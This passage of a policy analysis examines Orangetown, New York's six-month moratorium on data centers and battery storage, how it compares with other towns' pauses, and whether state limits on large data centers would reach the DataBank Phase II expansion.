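Orangetown most likely added batteries because it was already paying for a moratorium and holding a hearing, so including them took little extra work. Several New York towns have paused battery projects in recent years, partly because of the risk of fire. Three battery sites in the state caught fire in 2023, including one in Warwick, in neighboring Orange County. Stony Point, at the other end of Rockland County, drafted its own battery moratorium in 2026.

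The two subjects also overlap because data centers use batteries to keep computers running while backup generators start. The Town of York's data center moratorium listed battery storage among the technologies the town needed to study, along with cooling and backup generation. In Orangetown, county planners had asked DataBank to install batteries.

But batteries might also reduce the generator exhaust that neighbors complained about. A large enough system could carry a data center through a short power cut without starting the diesel generators. A general pause on batteries might delay that improvement, and it would be a shame if the board had not considered this. Even so, a six-month delay would do little harm, since few owners could plan, buy and install a large system much faster than that.

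The law's definition of battery storage matters more. The Town of Stony Point's *A Local Law Implementing a Moratorium on the Development and Construction* (2026) describes battery systems ranging from small ones in homes to large industrial ones. Chester's moratorium applies only to large-scale systems and Cortlandt's only to new commercial ones. If Orangetown's law has no such limit, a homeowner who wants a battery for solar panels might have to wait until spring, and existing data centers could have trouble replacing old batteries. The board probably intended neither, and Gillis's phrase "battery storage projects" suggests larger installations, but only the law's text can rule out these effects.

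### The rules the town still has to write

The moratorium only provides time for AKRF's memorandum and zoning amendments. As of early December 2026, neither draft amendments nor an extension of the moratorium has appeared publicly. Work may still be under way, since towns often keep drafts private until they are nearly ready.

The main decision is whether to allow data centers in the LIO zone, and on what terms. Making them a conditional use, an idea raised in the comprehensive plan, would probably be better than relying on the inspector's old decision.

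It would also be less restrictive than many residents may expect. When a New York town lists a conditional use, courts take this to mean that the town considers it generally suitable for the zone. A board can refuse a project that fails the conditions, but it has trouble rejecting a qualifying project solely because neighbors object. Residents who want no more data centers should ask the Town Board to prohibit them. Those who, like Heinlen, accept data centers in the right place should concentrate on the conditions.

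The conditions need to be specific. A condition such as "adequate distance from water supplies" would leave the Planning Board to argue over every application, whereas a minimum of 500 feet from a reservoir would be easy to apply. Phase II, at roughly 250 to 270 feet from Lake Tappan, would not meet that minimum. The town could also require applicants to measure the noise from their generators, state their yearly water use and show that a fuel spill could not reach the lake. AKRF should explain in its memorandum how it chose the numbers, because a developer could challenge a distance that seemed aimed at one property.

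The town also has to define a data center. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) points officials to advice from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, which warns that developers may describe their projects vaguely, such as by calling them "light industrial". Orangetown has some experience of this, since JPMorgan's data center came to the town as "Project Sycamore". A definition based on what the building does and how much power it uses would work whatever the developer called the project.

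A definition that is too broad could also cover the computer rooms in hospitals, schools and offices. One town listed in *New York Moratoria* addressed this in a 2026 zoning law that separately defined "accessory" data centers, which serve another use on the same property. The law did not add data centers to the list of allowed uses, which seems to prohibit them as the main use of a property. Orangetown could adopt the same distinction without prohibiting data centers as a main use.

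New zoning would not normally close the town's existing data centers, because a lawful use can usually continue when the rules change, although the owners may find it harder to expand. The Town Board will also have to decide whether the new rules cover pending applications, which may be the most important part of the rules for DataBank.

### Whether the town can finish by February

The new zoning will take longer to adopt than the moratorium because, unlike the moratorium, it is subject to SEQRA. Under state rules, changing the allowed uses on 25 acres or more is among the actions most likely to require a full environmental study, and DataBank's property alone covers 34 acres. The board could still issue a negative declaration, which would be reasonable if the new rules mainly added restrictions. If they opened more land to data centers, a full study would be harder to avoid, and the town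 could not finish one by February.

The county planners again get 30 days to comment, so they would need the draft by about January 22 for the board to vote on February 23, the last Tuesday before the earliest expiry date. The board would also have to advertise and hold another hearing.

On December 5, the town had just under 12 weeks left before the February 25 deadline. It had taken 11 weeks to prepare and pass the moratorium, a simpler law. The town can meet the deadline if AKRF's draft is nearly ready, but an extension seems more likely than not.

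To extend the moratorium, the board would probably have to pass another local law, with notice, a hearing and a county referral, so it should start by mid-January. Extensions are common for battery moratoria. Chester's, adopted in 2024, was still in effect in February 2026, when its board added six months. The Town of Islip, on Long Island, extended its six-month moratorium by 12 months, to September 30, 2026. The Town of Oyster Bay's *Local Law No. 5 of the year 2026* (2026) also added 12 months. These examples don't show how often towns finish on time, because towns that do don't need extensions.

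If the moratorium lapses before the new zoning is ready, companies could apply during the gap. The risk is limited, because an application filed in March would not protect a company from zoning adopted in May unless the Town Board again exempted pending applications, as it did for DataBank. The board could prevent a rush by announcing early that it won't grant another exemption.

### Shorter and longer pauses in other towns

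Other New York towns have made quite different choices about how long to pause and what to include.

| Town | Length | What the pause covers | Projects already proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orangetown | Six months | New applications for data centers and battery storage | Phase II continues |
| Clarkstown | Six months | Apartments, large subdivisions and some commercial and industrial projects, including AI data centers | Treatment not reported |
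| East Fishkill | Three years (planned) | Data centers | Developers were exploring a project, with no approval |
| Brookhaven | 18 months | Applications for AI data centers | Town boards told to refuse applications |
| Massena | None, after a vote against | Nothing | Existing rules apply |

Clarkstown, which borders Orangetown, has a much broader pause. The Town of Clarkstown's *Clarkstown Town Board Introduces Temporary Building Moratorium* (2026) gives the reasons as the need to update the town's preservation plan and concerns about traffic, the environment and public safety. The board set a hearing for September 15, and the pause was in place by the next day, according to News 12's *Clarkstown pauses large developments and AI data centers for six months* (2026).

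A moratorium that covers many kinds of development is easier to defend in court, but it also delays apartments, which people may need and which may not cause the problems it is meant to address. Clarkstown's notice refers to restricting "approval", so its law may cover some pending projects that a pause on new applications would miss. Clarkstown and Orangetown will probably both have pauses in force until at least late February, so for now a developer turned away by one town can't simply move to its neighbor.

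East Fishkill, in Dutchess County, acted at an earlier stage than Orangetown and was about to pass a moratorium in June, while developers were still considering a site there. Its supervisor, Nicholas D'Alessandro, said that landowners were free to explore new uses but that this was far from an approved project, according to News 12's *East Fishkill to pass moratorium on data centers* (2026). Pausing before anyone applies avoids the argument over exemptions that has taken up so much of Orangetown's time.

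Brookhaven also acted early, though a data center had already been proposed there. MacGowan (2026) reported in *Brookhaven Town OKs 18-month AI data center moratorium* that the Town Board approved the 18-month pause on July 16, as opposition grew to the proposed 176.6-megawatt center in Yaphank. That is more than four times the combined capacity of DataBank's two buildings. Newsday had calculated that the pause could block new plans until early 2028.

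Before the vote, Brookhaven had already told its Planning Board and its industrial development agency to refuse AI data center applications, according to South Shore Press' *Brookhaven Eyes Pause On AI Data Centers*. Kenny would not interfere with her town's Planning Board. Her caution was sounder on this point, because an applicant could have asked what law allowed Brookhaven's boards to refuse it, and they had none until the town passed its moratorium.

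Massena, near the Canadian border, voted down a moratorium, so its existing rules still apply. The town can still change its zoning, but a developer may get approval first. Lansing held a hearing on a proposed one-year moratorium in September 2025 and then withdrew the proposal. Opponents of a large data center there have since gone to court. A moratorium might not have prevented the lawsuit, but it would have given the town time to clarify its rules.

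A short moratorium costs landowners less and is easier to defend in court. It also keeps some pressure on the town, since the board has to publicly explain any extension. But six months is hardly enough time to hire experts, study noise and water, draft zoning, and get it through county review and a public hearing.

A longer moratorium gives a town time for a proper study, including a full environmental review of the new zoning if it needs one. The risks are that the work slows and that a court finds the moratorium too long. In its Lake Tahoe decision, the US Supreme Court suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". East Fishkill's three years would exceed the Lake Tahoe bans, which totaled 32 months, so the town would need to show steady progress.

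Given its task, Orangetown would probably have done better to set a moratorium of nine months to a year and write a date for the first zoning draft into the law. A moratorium of that length is still short enough to defend, and residents could have used the date to see by the halfway point whether the town was on schedule.

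## State limits on data centers and whether they reach Orangetown

The New York State limits on data centers in force in early December 2026 do not stop DataBank's Phase II. An executive order from Governor Kathy Hochul holds up state environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more, and DataBank's two buildings would together reach about 42 MW. In June, the Legislature passed a broader bill that covers data centers of 20 MW or more and would probably include the campus. Hochul has neither signed nor vetoed it, and it would do less for Orangetown than its supporters suggest.

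### The Responsible Data Center Development Act

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, introduced the bill on June 1, 2026, and Didi Barrett sponsored it in the Assembly. Both houses passed it on June 4, in the final hours of the session. The Assembly voted 102 to 39. The Senate vote was 44 to 16 according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026), but 43 to 17 according to TechInformed's *New York May Temporarily Freeze New Large Data Centers*. Newsday reported that the votes fell largely along party lines, although PRIA's *Enacts the responsible data center development act* lists a Republican, Anil Beephan Jr., among the Assembly cosponsors. The Senate substituted the Assembly's version for its own, so the bill passed as A11560.

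The pause has drawn the most attention. The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would bar the state Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), for one year after the law took effect, from issuing any new approval to a data center with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. After that, the company would have to hold a public hearing in the host community at least three months before the DEC could approve the project. The hearing notice would have to explain the expected energy and water use and list any public subsidies.

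The DEC would have 18 months to publish a study of data centers across the state. The study would have to cover each center's air pollution and noise, at regular intervals from the property line out to half a mile. For neighbors of the Bloomberg data center, the noise figures could be the most useful part of the bill. But the pause would last only 12 months, so the DEC could start issuing permits again six months before the study was due.

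Utilities would have to put large data centers in a separate customer class and charge that class the full cost of serving it, including any new lines. A yearly adjustment would also charge data centers for any rise in energy prices they caused. This would largely answer Betsy Longendorfer's question about what DataBank would add to residents' bills, although regulators may struggle to work out how much of a price rise one industry caused. Utilities would have until June 2030 to fully implement the new rates.

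The bill would require data centers of 5 MW or more to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90 percent from 2040. Its text would let them buy renewable electricity under contract and require them to generate only as much on site as is feasible, although Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*, reported that they would have to produce their own energy. The amount generated on site may be small, since solar panels on a roof as large as Phase II's entire floor area would supply roughly 1 percent of the electricity DataBank expects the building to use.

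The labor rules also start at 5 MW. Builders would have to pay prevailing wages, the rates New York requires on public works, unless they had signed an agreement with construction unions. They would also have to provide apprenticeships or other training and use American iron and steel.

### Hochul's executive order

Hochul initially opposed a statewide pause. In May she said she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium" and didn't want the state to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry. On July 14, she signed Executive Order No. 62, which made New York the first state with such a pause.

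She said the scale of the projects, with 30 applications pending in the state, had helped change her mind. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), data centers and other large users had asked the grid operator for nearly 12,000 MW by May. Her office told Newsday that an order would address residents' concerns more quickly than the bill. Facilities Dive reported that the order also gave the state time to work through the bill, which would affect existing data centers too.

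The order requires the DEC to stop processing discretionary permits, which are those that require its judgment, for building or expanding data centers that use or could use 50 MW or more. The order covers applications that the DEC had not declared complete by July 14. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* lists exemptions for facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research.

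Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) finds no fixed deadline in the order, while the law firm Anderson Kill notes that the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, must finish a statewide impact statement within 12 months. Both seem to be right. The 12-month deadline applies to the study, but the pause ends only when the department delivers the study and its findings, so a late study would extend the pause. The bill's pause, by contrast, would end after a year even if the DEC had not finished its study.

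### The bill in December 2026

The bill had not yet reached the governor on December 2, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). The delay is normal because Hochul's office calls for bills in batches and she has often left controversial ones until late in the year, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026). She has until the end of December to decide.

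Gonzalez has spent much of that time campaigning. The August 25 rally in Orangetown was part of a tour she led with Food & Water Watch. Another event, in Lansing, drew about 200 people, according to *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026). After the November election, she argued that the results had strengthened the case for more safeguards and took the campaign to Rochester, according to *Gonzalez renews data center bill push* (2026). More than 100 people joined her on December 2 to call on Hochul to sign.

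The technology industry prefers the order. Julie Samuels, who leads Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, called Hochul's position "pretty moderate". According to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), industry representatives have warned that a moratorium could give data center companies the impression that they are not welcome in New York. Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent in the election, objected even to the order, saying it could stifle innovation in AI.

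The industry has a better argument about size. *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (New York State Senate, 2026) applies "hyperscale" to facilities over 20 MW. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) puts hyperscale at typically more than 100 MW, so the bill would also cover regional data centers that few people in the industry would call hyperscale. But noise and fuel storage can trouble neighbors at much smaller sites, so a low threshold makes more sense for those problems than for strain on the grid.

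The Rockland County Business Journal said in July that Hochul would probably veto the bill because she had issued her own order. A veto looks less certain now, because she made the pause a centerpiece of her campaign and voters in an August Siena University poll supported it by two to one. But those voters may not want the bill's extra rules.

Hochul could also sign the bill in return for changes. In these deals, known as chapter amendments, the governor signs a bill and lawmakers agree to pass the changes the following year (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). Hochul made at least five such deals in a batch of 61 bills that she finished on November 23. If she asked for a 50 MW threshold or an exemption for pending applications, the pause would not apply to Phase II.

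### Both thresholds applied to DataBank

Whether the state limits reach Orangetown depends on which buildings the state counts. This table uses the capacities Cleanview lists and the limit of the existing substation.

| What the state counts | Peak demand (MW) | Bill (20 MW or more) | Order (50 MW or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase II alone | 14 | Below | Below |
| Phase I alone | 28 | Above | Below |
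| Both phases | 42 | Above | Below |
| The most the substation can deliver | 45 | Above | Below |
| Both phases as first designed | 56 | Above | Above |

The order does not apply to DataBank however the state counts, though it might have applied to the original design. DataBank shrank Phase II months before the order, so the change was not a response to it, but the company now has a good reason not to return to the larger version.

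The bill counts the whole DataBank campus as one data center, because it defines a data center as all facilities "under common ownership or control at the same site" and both buildings are on one property. DataBank could not easily avoid this by putting Phase II in a separate company, because the definition includes indirect control. Counting only the power available to the computers would not help DataBank either, because Phase I alone has about 20 MW of that and Phase II would add perhaps 10.

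The bill has no exemption for pending applications, so having applied early would not help DataBank as it did under the town's moratorium. The bill exempts large data centers that start construction on or before the day the law takes effect, but Phase II has no site plan approval, so DataBank can't start building it in time.

But the campus definition could also help DataBank. If the two buildings are one data center, the company could argue that construction of that data center began years ago, with Phase I, and that the whole campus is therefore exempt. However, the bill separately exempts renewals and changes to existing permits, a provision existing data centers would hardly need if they were already exempt from the pause. A court would probably reject DataBank's argument, but the wording is ambiguous enough to support a lawsuit. Lawmakers could clarify it by adding a sentence about expansions.

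### Whether the bill would protect Orangetown

County legislator Beth Davidson correctly said in August that Hochul's order would not stop the DataBank expansion. She also said the bill would give communities like Orangetown "the protections we need", which is only partly right.

The bill pauses only DEC approvals, so it can't delay Phase II unless the project needs one. Local reports don't list the state permits involved, and DataBank says it needs none for wetlands. The project very likely needs permission under the state's stormwater rules, because its drawings show more than 12 acres of disturbed land and the rules generally apply to construction that disturbs an acre or more. It may also need an air permit for its generators. The bill covers every "form of approval", which looks broad enough to include both. But the pause would not apply if DataBank could get what it needs by changing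 a permit it already holds for Phase I.

Even if the pause applied, it might cause little or no delay to the project. If Hochul signed the bill in December 2026, the pause would end in December 2027. The DEC normally can't issue permits for Phase II until the Planning Board has accepted a final EIS, and that review could easily take most of 2027. DataBank could write its study during the pause.

The bill's permanent rules would affect DataBank more, but not all of them would apply to Phase II.

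| Part of the bill | Smallest project covered | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency goals | 1 MW | Covered |
| Renewable energy and labor rules | 5 MW | Covered |
| Local hearing before a DEC approval | 20 MW | Covered with Phase I, if it needs a new approval |
| Separate utility rates | 20 MW | Covered with Phase I |
| Community benefits and water protection | A new 20 MW data center, or an expansion that adds 20 MW | Probably not covered |

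The water protection in the last row would probably not apply to Phase II, which is a serious gap for Orangetown. The bill would make large data centers pay for measures to prevent water pollution in the host community, but an existing center would have to pay only if it added at least 20 MW, and Phase II would add 14 MW.

She also said the bill would give Rockland County a "meaningful voice" in whether, where and how companies build data centers. The required hearing would give residents useful information, especially about subsidies, but it would not let the county or the town refuse a project. Orangetown's zoning and Planning Board already give it more power than the hearing would.

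The bill could help the town more with future applicants. If Orangetown's moratorium lapses before the new zoning is ready, a company could apply for a 30 MW data center in March 2027. Hochul's order would not affect that project, but the bill would keep the DEC from approving it until the end of 2027, which would give the town several more months to finish its rules.

Other state policies might bring Orangetown more money than the bill would. Hochul's administration suggests that a data center should provide $1 million in local benefits for each megawatt it uses, or about $14 million for Phase II. The state doesn't require this, however, and may not intend it for projects this small. In July, Hochul was also talking with lawmakers about ending sales tax breaks for data centers. JPMorgan's exemption shows how much that could matter in Orangetown, but ending the breaks would take another law.

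### How state and town limits work together

Neither the state's limits nor the town's moratorium replaces the other. The order does not cover local permits, and the bill has no clause overriding local laws. The state would withhold environmental permits while the town decides what its zoning allows, and a developer that needs both approvals has to wait for both. New York's highest court accepted a similar division in 2014, when it let towns use zoning to ban fracking even though the state regulated drilling.

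A Georgia bill would bar local governments from permitting data centers until December 2028, and a Pennsylvania bill would authorize them to prohibit data centers, according to the Rockefeller Institute. In New York the choice stays with the town, since a state pause does not require Orangetown to reject a project and the end of a pause would not require it to approve one.

The Planning Board could therefore keep reviewing Phase II during a state pause and could approve the site plan, but DataBank could not build until it received any DEC permit it still needed. Neither state pause would apply to a new data center below 20 MW, so the town's rules would be the main protection.

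Hochul's order may matter more at the 1547 data center, whose owners describe a second building with a 60 MW substation. If that building could use 50 MW or more and still needs a discretionary DEC permit, the order would delay it even if the town's moratorium did not.
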